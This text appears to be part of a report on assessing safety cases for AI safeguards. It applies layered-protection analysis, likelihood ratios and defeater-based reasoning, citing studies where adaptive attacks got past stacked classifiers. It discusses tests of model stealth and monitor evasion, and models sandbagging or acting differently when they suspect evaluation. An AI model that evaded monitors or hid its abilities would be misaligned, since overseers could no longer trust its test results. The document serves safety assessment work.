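Chemical plants and fuel depots use a method called layers of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. If a fuel tank's level gauge fails once in ten years, an operator misses the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

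The analyst may include only independent protection layers in the multiplication. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer*, such a layer must be able to stop the accident without being impaired by the event that started it or by any other layer. The plant must also validate, maintain and audit the layer, restrict access to it, and manage changes to it. A layer that isn't independent normally gets no credit, as *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* (2015) explains. If the alarm in the example takes its reading from the faulty gauge, the estimate worsens to one overflow in 1,000 years.

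Analysts make this mistake in practice. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield in England, and the vapour exploded. British regulators later reviewed the analyses that similar sites submitted, and Chambers and Pearson (2011) report in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that some handled dependence between layers inconsistently. For example, a supposedly independent alarm may rely on the operator already watching the tank fill, or on a valve that another layer uses. The applicable standard allows a shared component if it is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layers, but Chambers and Pearson warn that this is hard to demonstrate.

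*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the industry guidance written after the accident, lets an analyst take credit for at most two functions that share a control system, or one if a failure of that system started the accident being analyzed. In the simplest and most cautious approach, the analyst also assumes that a person whose error started the accident will not respond correctly to the alarm.

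### Whether separately built systems fail independently

Two layers can fail together even if they share no components. The best-known evidence comes from software. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote of their outputs, assuming that the versions would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

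Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters accepted it, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests.

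Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the rates the experiment recorded. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The programmers came from two universities, and the common faults that the experimenters first analysed all involved versions from both, so a shared education at one university doesn't explain the joint failures. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

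Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. It also shows only that several versions together may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, which is enough to make failures coincide. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of the attacks in the hardest tenth and none of the others. Each then misses 1 attack in 100 overall. Even if they fail independently on any given hard attack, 1% of that tenth gets past both, or 1 attack in 1,000 overall. An attacker who has learned to send only hard attacks gets 1 in 100 past both.

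Programs written by different AI models also seem to share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

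### What AI safeguards may share

To find components that might fail together, analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, look for similarities in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. For AI safeguards, the corresponding similarities include a common base model, training data from the same source, and a single team that updates every layer. Some layers also depend directly on others:

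| Layers | What they may share | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and a classifier | A base model or training examples | Send the classifier requests that got past the refusals |
| Classifiers for requests and for answers | A written definition of dangerous content | Ask outside experts what the definition leaves out |
| A classifier and human monitoring | Reviewers see only conversations the classifier flagged | Have them review a random sample of the rest |
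| A classifier and account bans | Bans that depend on the classifier's flags | See whether people using a known bypass lose their accounts |

Identity checks are probably more independent of a classifier, because they examine the customer while the classifier examines the text. An attacker with an approved account still gets past them.

Published measurements of how often AI safeguards fail together are recent and few. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Of the 560 actions in the test that should have been blocked, two AI judges from the same company each missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the other missed. In the beta-factor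 model this corresponds to a β of about 46%, far above the values for oil and gas equipment.

A list of 174 fixed rules worked much better as a second layer than a second judge did. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either judge. Combined with one of the judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. Yang also converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Pairs of judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. Replacing a judge with one from another company made little difference.

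A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they stopped nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. Yang found no dependence between the rules' failures and the judges' in the data, but didn't establish that they fail independently. Nobody in the test adapted to the safeguards, either. Yang warns that somebody familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all, leaving only the judge to stop it.

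Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attacks that adapt, against seven safeguards on two small open models. They separate three questions that people often confuse:

- Can an attacker who tailors an attack to each safeguard get the same harmful requests past both?
- Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker get through the whole assembled system?

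On the more weakly aligned model, Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked six of the safeguards separately, leaving out the strongest. For 47% of requests, the attacks got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% of requests got through, so the separate tests had overstated the protection of the combined system. The best single layer let through 65%. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have predicted that only 14% of requests would get through. That prediction is too low partly because it counts the model's own resistance six times, and 26% of attacks failed even without a safeguard.

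Much of the shared failure occurred because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard agreed on which requests succeeded about as closely as any pair of safeguards did. The seventh safeguard, a separate classifier, let through 3% of attacks on its own, and all seven together let through 2%. That difference is too small to show that the other six added anything. Developers most want to combine strong safeguards, but these fail too rarely for a test of this size to measure how their failures are related.

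Extra layers also make a system refuse more harmless requests. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of a set of these requests, more than the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

### Earning credit for a second layer

A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the second layer on attacks that have already beaten the first. If the second layer stops all 300 of 300 such attacks, the rule of three puts its miss rate on them below 1 in 100 with about 95% confidence. The developer can multiply this rate by the first layer's miss rate, because it already reflects any weaknesses the two layers share. The attacks must be typical of those that get past the first layer in use, and they must differ substantially from one another, because 300 rewordings of one jailbreak would count as little more than one test.

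Measuring how often safeguard layers all miss the same attack takes a lot of testing. If the first layer misses 1 attack in 100, testers need about 30,000 attempts to collect 300 misses. If none of those attempts is a joint miss, the result would directly support a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Red-teamers can collect first-layer misses faster by attacking that layer alone, but the results then describe the attacks they chose rather than a random sample of attacks. Assuming that the layers fail independently would avoid this testing, but that assumption also needs evidence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

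The developer must also identify what the layers share and test attacks on the whole system, since one layer can change the input the next one receives. An update to a shared base model can weaken both layers at once, so the developer needs to repeat the tests after such an update.

In the running example, the account bans are the second layer. If the bans depend on the classifier's flags, someone who uses the red team's bypass raises no flag and keeps the account. The bans then deserve no credit against someone who already has the bypass. They may still deserve credit for making the bypass harder to find, because failed attempts do raise flags. The developer has to make separate claims about these two cases.

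### Grading the whole when dependence is unknown

If we don't know how the failures of two layers are related, the chance that both miss an attack can be as high as the smaller of their two miss rates. For example, if each layer misses 1 attack in 100, both could miss the same 1 in 100. The cautious grade for the series is therefore the grade of its strongest layer, provided that adding the others doesn't weaken that layer.

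A developer who wants partial credit can state a β and defend it. There are no field data on β for AI safeguards comparable to those from oil and gas. Yang's result suggests that 10% would be optimistic for two similar AI judges. A reviewer could reasonably start at 50%, which would give a joint miss rate of 1 in 199, and accept a lower β only when tests on the first layer's misses support it.

The strongest layer may differ from one kind of attack to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifier let through 3% of one kind and 19% of a second, which had a much smaller search budget. An assessor should therefore take the best layer's miss rate for each kind of attack and grade the whole system on the highest of those rates. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of disguised requests but 20% of requests split into harmless-looking parts, and a monitor misses 30% of the first kind and 5% of the second.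 Together they miss at most 1% of the disguised requests and 5% of the split ones, however much their failures overlap. The assessor would grade the pair at 5%, the classifier alone at 20% and the monitor alone at 30%.

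## How strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim

A developer with good test results still has to show how far they support a claim about real attackers. The evidential weight of a result is how much more expected the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(E|C) / P(E|not C).

The likelihood ratio, P(E|C) / P(E|not C), measures how strongly evidence E supports claim C. P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. A ratio of 10 favours the claim, and a ratio of 1/10 counts just as strongly against it.

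Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio, now called Good's measure, to break codes in the Second World War. The logarithm is positive for evidence that supports the claim, negative for evidence against it and zero for irrelevant evidence. An assessor can add the logarithms for several pieces of evidence, provided the pieces are independent of each other both if the claim is true and if it is false.

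Decision-makers usually ask for something else, the posterior probability P(C|E), which is how likely the claim is now that the evidence is in. The posterior also depends on the prior, which is how likely the claim was beforehand. If we write both as odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

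| Probability before the evidence | After, with a ratio of 1 | With a ratio of 3 | With a ratio of 10 | With a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.85% | 99.98% |

Strong evidence for a claim can still leave it improbable. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses the textbook example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, but if 1% of the population has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. People asked for this probability answer about 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these people are instead reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis.

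### A weak test and a high posterior

The opposite mistake is more tempting in a safety case, because developers usually start out confident. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it in their 2025 report with a model of software testing, where the claim is that a system is correct and the evidence is that it passed its tests. Whether it passes depends partly on the test oracle, the person or program that judges whether the system's answers are right. In a test of an AI safeguard, the oracle is the grader who decides whether an attack succeeded.

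The model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with tables showing how the probability of each depends on others. The specification, which describes what the software should do, has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is, the system has a 99% chance of being correct too; otherwise, the chance is 50%. Engineers derive the test oracle from the same specification, so one mistake in it can make the system wrong and also keep the test from catching the error.

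In this model, a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is only about 3. The probability that a system is correct, given that it passed, is still 99.49%, mostly because the prior was already 98.5%. Failing is much stronger evidence, because an incorrect system is about 45 times as likely to fail as a correct one. But the prior is so high that a system that fails still has a 59% chance of being correct.

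Bloomfield and Rushby then add a check before testing begins. Engineers assess whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is right, and start testing only if it scores well. An incorrect system now passes 13.33% of the time and a correct one 99.45%, which raises the ratio to about 7.5. This more than doubles the weight of the test evidence, but the posterior rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%. A manager who looked at the posterior alone might conclude that the check was hardly worth doing.

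The published tables don't quite produce these figures. They put the chance that an incorrect system passes with a bad oracle at 30%, but the published results only come out if it is about 86%. With 30%, an incorrect system would pass about 14% of the time before the check and 8% after it, and the check would still nearly double the ratio, from about 7 to 13. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" all the probabilities in the model, and that it is useful for seeing how the results change when an input does.

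A developer can apply the same idea to a safeguard by checking the graders before counting successful attacks. When graders miss successes, as the AI Security Leaderboard's automatic graders did, a bad safeguard is more likely to have a record with no successful attacks, so the likelihood ratio of such a record falls.

### Other measures of support

The likelihood ratio is one of many confirmation measures, which philosophers have proposed to express how far evidence supports a claim. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared the posterior with the prior:

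log [P(C|E) / P(C)].

Barrett and colleagues likewise describe weight as the change from prior to posterior. Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

[P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)].

The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure always ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio. In the testing model, adding the testability check raises the measure from 0.50 to 0.76. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of test evidence that scores zero, and so provides no support, until there is further evidence about the requirements and the oracle.

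Keynes' measure and the likelihood ratio can rank evidence differently. Suppose one test raises the probability of a claim from 98.5% to 99.5%, and another raises the probability of a different claim from 10% to 15%. The second test scores higher on Keynes' measure, because it multiplied the probability by 1.5 and the first test multiplied it by only 1.01. But the first test has the higher likelihood ratio, 3 compared with 1.6. Keynes' measure is a poor way to grade evidence for something the developer already believes, because even a perfect test could hardly raise a probability that starts at 98.5%.

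Keynes' measure does have a practical advantage. An assessor can calculate it either from P(C|E) and P(C) or from P(E|C) and P(E), and if the two answers differ, the assessor's judgements are inconsistent. To use Good's measure, an assessor has to imagine that the claim is false and ask how surprising the evidence would then be. Bloomfield and Rushby think that assessors benefit from considering a claim from several such points of view. They advise against treating a score on any one measure as a rigid criterion, and recommend qualitative judgements informed by numerical experiments.

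### What "not C" contains

P(E|C) is often easy to estimate, but P(E|not C) is harder because a safeguard can be inadequate in many ways. The likelihood ratio works well for comparing one exact hypothesis with another, as Monney (2013), in *From Likelihood to Plausibility*, explains, but less well when a hypothesis bundles several possibilities together. Suppose a developer claims a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 and offers 3,000 clean tests as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the alternative:

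| Alternative miss rate | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Likelihood ratio in favour of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | less than one in a trillion | about 9 trillion |

The tests rule out a terrible classifier but barely distinguish a very good one from a fairly good one. To get a single ratio, an assessor would have to average the chances in the middle column, giving more weight to the more plausible alternatives. Two assessors who agree on every row can therefore still disagree about the ratio.

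*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) offers a version for several rival hypotheses, in which each hypothesis's weight is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the hypotheses. For miss rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the clean tests give weights of 73%, 22% and 5%. These equal the posterior probabilities only if the assessor considered the three rates equally likely before the tests.

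Evidence that fits a claim can count against it. I. J. Good imagined someone who knows they live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that aren't ravens. The first world also has 100 ravens, all black, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. The person picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

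### An outside review of Google DeepMind's evidence

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the April 2026 paper discussed earlier, also graded how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims. The six reviewers had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, and some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a group total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

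DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge). DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argued from the results that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

For each claim, two of the reviewers asked whether these results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They then chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true. In choosing a grade, they considered whether the tests were a reasonable stand-in for the ability (proxy validity), whether the model really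 did badly on them (performance), and how far the results carried over to real use (transfer).

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity: do the tests reflect the ability? | moderate | weak |
| Performance: does the model do badly on the tests? | moderate | moderate |
| Transfer: does the model lack the ability that matters in deployment? | weak | weak |

Two of the stealth tests provided most of the support. One required the model to do something subversive and cover its tracks, and the other required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A long strategic task provided less support because a stealthy model that was bad at planning would fail it too. The grades for the other two tests are less clear, because one appendix of the review describes them as weak evidence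 about stealth, while another counts them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

The eleven tests of situational awareness had a different problem, which was that they overlapped. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios of eleven independent tests would give 2,048, but multiplying the ratios of three would give 8.

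Transfer got weak grades because the tests mostly examined the model by itself in a single session. A company that deploys a model may give it tools, memory and documents that describe its surroundings. With these, a model that failed every test could still have the awareness needed to cause harm.

### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers could have estimated likelihood ratios but decided not to publish any. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to combine simply. A more precise calculation also wouldn't have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment.

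The two reviewers who weighed the evidence did so without numbers and still reported that the outputs were "not directly useful". They valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, and they recommend it to other reviewers who have time. They don't explain the remark further, but one likely reason is that DeepMind had never stated how much confidence the decision required, so nobody could say whether "weak confirmation" was enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), from a follow-up project with the same lead author, reuses DeepMind's case for an invented robotics company and keeps the weighing step as a way to check that an argument rests on facts.

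Using AI models to weigh evidence would not make the weighing objective. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence and stated a probability after each one. Every model changed its probability in the right direction on average, but also overreacted. When the models departed from the experts' ranking of the evidence, they tended to do so together, so a panel of models could easily repeat one model's error.

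Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the DeepMind safety team's work in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* without mentioning the review. They write that the stealth and awareness tests assess what a model can do when nobody monitors it, and whether it can evade monitors on tasks that need difficult reasoning. DeepMind also used the tests in its risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewers complained, among other things, that DeepMind had done nothing to rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has a section on this subject under chemical and biological risks.

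### Evidence that would look the same either way

A model that deliberately underperforms is likely to produce a reassuring test result even if the claim is false. The reviewers point out that testing for strategic awareness is circular, because a model that has some would have both the means and the incentive to fail the test.

We can calculate how much this weakens the evidence. Let a model without the dangerous ability fail the test 95% of the time, and let a model that has the ability and doesn't hide it fail 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 19. Now let q be the chance that a model with the ability hides it, in which case it fails 95% of the time, just like a model without the ability:

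| Chance that a capable model hides its ability (q) | Likelihood ratio of this test | Upper limit for any such test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | none |
| 10% | 6.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The strength of this evidence is at most 1/q, because the reassuring result occurs at least q times as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Longer or harder tests of the same kind can't provide evidence stronger than this. To raise the limit, a developer has to lower q, for example by making tests harder to distinguish from real use.

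The calculation also applies to tests of safeguards. If an assistant refuses more often when it suspects a test, some attacks that fail in the test would succeed in real use. Nobody can measure q directly from a model's behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. A mention therefore doesn't show that a model acted differently, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

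Models can also behave worse when they detect an evaluation. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes did so because it treated the evaluation as a test of its strategic ability. A bad result would then overstate the danger. Before correcting for this effect, an assessor needs some evidence of whether the model behaves better or worse when it detects an evaluation.

Monitoring is also weaker evidence when it misses misuse, because a count of confirmed misuse leaves out everyone who got past the monitors. The US Army Air Force faced the same problem during the Second World War, when it wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. The returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because planes hit there were less likely to return.

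### Grading the running example

The developer in the running example has three pieces of evidence for its claim that the classifier and the account bans cut the number of novices who get sustained help to under a tenth. Each bears more directly on some narrower claim than on that one. A careful reviewer might give these grades, on the DeepMind reviewers' scale:

| Evidence | Narrow claim | Grade for the narrow claim | Grade for the developer's claim |
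|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 failed test attacks | The system blocks attacks like those the testers sent | strong confirmation | weak confirmation |
| One bypass in 400 expert hours, since fixed | The system the experts attacked had no reliable bypass | disconfirmation | mixed or neutral |
| Four months without confirmed misuse | Nobody misused the assistant in ways the monitors recognise | moderate confirmation | mixed or neutral |

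The 3,000 attacks are strong evidence about attacks of the same kind, as the bounds calculated earlier show. But real novices may do things the testers didn't, such as copying a jailbreak from the internet or spreading a project over many harmless-looking questions. If the tests came before the fix, the developer has proof that a system with a reliable bypass can pass them. If an assessor expects a clean record 95% of the time when the developer's claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6.

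The developer's claim also covers what the classifier and the bans add. If the model would have refused all the attacks by itself, the record would have been just as clean with a useless classifier, and the likelihood ratio for the classifier's contribution would be 1.

The tests may not support the part of the claim about account bans at all. Bloomfield and Rushby use a playing card to show how easily this goes unnoticed. Learning that a card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the chance that the card is red stays at one half. Evidence can support a combined claim without supporting every part of it, so they require separate support for each part.

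Whether the red team's result supports the claim depends on how many bypasses the assessor expected. Suppose 400 expert hours would find an average of one bypass in an adequate system and five in an inadequate one. If bypasses are found independently, finding exactly one favours the claim by about 11 to 1. If the averages are instead 0.2 and one, the same finding counts against the claim by more than 2 to 1. The developer has no record of similar red-team exercises to show which averages are right. The fix removes one known weakness, but nobody has reported a new attempt to attack the repaired system.

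Four months without confirmed misuse would be likely even if the safeguards were poor. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 40% chance that somebody got sustained help during those months, and a 30% chance that the monitors would have confirmed such a case. There would then be an 88% chance of no confirmed misuse, so the likelihood ratio could be at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. Even if the monitors confirmed 90% of cases, the limit would rise only to about 1.6, because serious attempts are rare. If the monitors only see conversations that the classifier flags, they would miss the people who got past it, and the ratio would be close to 1.

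The red team's result and the monitoring record both get the grade "mixed or neutral", but for different reasons. The red team's result is informative but points both ways, while the monitoring record hardly bears on the claim. The grade alone doesn't show this difference, so it needs a sentence of explanation.

The developer can also use likelihoods to decide what evidence to collect next. If it already has evidence E₁, new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim by

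P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁).

New evidence helps most when it is unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim is also true. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should look for diverse evidence instead of more of the same. Suppose an assessor currently gives the developer's claim a 50% chance of being true. If another 3,000 attacks of the same kind were run, the chance that they would all fail might be 95% if the claim is true and 85% if it is false. That result would raise the probability of the claim to only 53%. A new red team attacking the repaired system might have a 70% chance of finding nothing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding nothing would raise the probability from 50% to 88%.

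## Doubts that would overturn a claim

The grades in the running example depended on specific worries, such as whether the testers sent their attacks before the developer fixed the bypass. Another way to grade a claim is to list such worries and count how many the developer can remove. Safety engineers call each one a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, piece of evidence or step of the argument may fail.

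*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) developed this idea into a method that engineers now call eliminative argumentation. The method follows the philosopher Francis Bacon's principle that people should become more confident in a hypothesis as they identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) accordingly describes confidence as "absence of doubt".

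Goodenough and colleagues explain three kinds of defeater with the argument that Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen:

| Kind | What it attacks | Harry's citizenship | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim | Harry renounced British citizenship | Many novices are using a bypass |
| Undermining | the evidence | Harry was really born in London | The graders missed attacks that succeeded |
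| Undercutting | the inference | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | The test attacks were unlike those of real novices |

Only a rebutting defeater makes the claim false. Other defeaters undermine the argument for it. For example, if Harry was born in London, we can no longer argue that he is British because he was born in Bermuda, but he may still be British.

### Counting the doubts removed

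Goodenough and colleagues consider a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that the block fails every time it runs. For each block, the possibility that it does contain such an error is a rebutting defeater, and running the block successfully eliminates it. One test runs three of the blocks without a failure, which eliminates three of the four defeaters and gives a score of 3/4. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this kind of score a Baconian probability.

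A score of 2/4 means that two of four known doubts are gone. Despite its name, the score is not a probability, and it can't be reduced like an ordinary fraction, because 1/2 would wrongly suggest that there were only two doubts. Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a gross error. The probability that the program has none is then 99.6% before the test and 99.9% after it, while the Baconian score rises from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues think the score gives more insight than the probability into why the test should increase confidence.

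Three other doubts about this claim would undermine the evidence: the test oracle may be wrong, the results may come from another version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The example leaves all three open. A short proof eliminates one undercutting defeater, the doubt that the inference is invalid, so the overall score is 4/8.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the score doesn't measure how much more confident anyone should become when a doubt is removed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a doubt raises confidence or only restores the confidence people had before they thought of the doubt. The score also doesn't reflect how thoroughly a doubt was removed, so if 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove it, another 15,000 don't change the score.

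### Three hard cases for the score

Suppose a safeguard has one fatal doubt and twenty trivial ones. A developer who removes only the trivial doubts scores 20/21, while one who removes only the fatal doubt scores 1/21, even though the second developer's safeguard is much safer. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that doubts differ in likelihood and importance, but leave weighting them to later work.

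The score also depends on how finely the doubts are divided. Suppose three of four doubts have been removed, for a score of 3/4. If the developer splits one of the removed doubts into five, the score rises to 7/8. If a critic instead splits the remaining doubt into five, it falls to 3/8, although nobody has learned anything new about the safeguard either way. Goodenough and colleagues found the same problem in their own example. The program has only two possible paths through its blocks, and the test covers one of them, so an argument about paths scores 1/2 while the argument about blocks scores 3/4. They conclude that scores from different arguments can't be compared.

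The score counts only the doubts that someone thought of. A careless developer who lists two doubts and removes both scores 2/2, which counts as total confidence, while a careful one who lists ten and removes nine scores 9/10. Goodenough and colleagues compare this to hazard analysis, which can't be expected to find every hazard either, but a developer graded on its score has a reason to stop looking for doubts.

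A reviewer can roughly estimate how many doubts are missing by having two teams search separately, as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. If one team finds 12 doubts, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because some doubts are harder for everyone to find.

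The list of doubts is more useful than the score. BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment such as cars, and it used eliminative induction, the reasoning behind the method, for its 2018 certification. The company says the approach is not quantitative, but lets people doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and seems to make the assurance case "more honest". This is modest evidence that the method helps, because the company is describing its own work.

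### Indefeasibility

Assurance 2.0 requires an argument to be indefeasible, rather than counting the doubts about it. Bloomfield and Rushby use this term to mean that the developer has considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They also use this standard to decide when work on a case can stop. The developer may leave some doubts unresolved if it has examined them and is confident that they wouldn't change the decision, so the standard doesn't require certainty.

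When a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that rests on it count as unsupported. Someone must then investigate the defeater. If it is right, or "sustained" in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the developer must change the argument or the system. If it is wrong, the claim regains its support, and the record stays in the case for later reviewers with the same doubt. The developer can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough.

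This rule solves two of the score's problems. One unanswered fatal doubt blocks the whole case, no matter how many trivial doubts the developer has removed. Splitting one doubt into five doesn't change the result, because the developer has to answer all five. But a case can still look indefeasible because nobody searched hard enough for objections.

Barrett and colleagues think developers are badly placed to do this search alone, because they are trying to show that their own system is safe. They recommend that the team behind the case search first, then specialists elsewhere in the company, then outsiders, with revisions after each round. One technique is to imagine that the case has failed and ask for the most likely reason. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had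 no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Doubts a developer may leave in place

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which combines the likelihood that the developer is wrong to accept a doubt with the worst consequences if it is. They compare this risk with a threshold for concern:

| Class | Meaning | May it remain at the final assessment? |
|---|---|---|
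| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and total severity stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts that are trivial even together | Yes |

A user's report of a successful jailbreak that the developer couldn't reproduce might raise a minor doubt about a safeguard. Ten such reports might be acceptable but a hundred would not be, so someone has to count them.

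The classes are hard to apply when the worst consequences are extreme. Suppose a biological attack could kill 100,000 people and the threshold is one expected death a year. A doubt then falls below the threshold only if it has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of leading to such an attack. Few developers could defend such a low figure for any serious doubt about a classifier.

Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 doesn't provide a method for estimating these risks. They also describe a circular problem with new kinds of attack. A developer that can't foresee an attack may promise to monitor for it, but the monitoring may miss it. To accept that doubt, the developer must estimate the risk from an attack it knows nothing about. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers rely more on resilience, by arguing that the system and its surroundings could cope with surprises. They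 also propose "contextual doubt", a category for changes in the outside world that the developer doesn't control.

### Attackers who adapt and systems that change

Bloomfield and Rushby developed their standard mainly for systems such as flight controls, which their engineers understand almost completely. An assurance case sets out reasons for confidence that should already be part of the design. In a longer report, they warn that it may be infeasible to find such reasons afterwards for machine learning systems, because these lack the structure that could provide them.

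The UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, so attackers could credibly find a new way past almost any safeguard. A claim that nobody will get past the classifier therefore can't be indefeasible.

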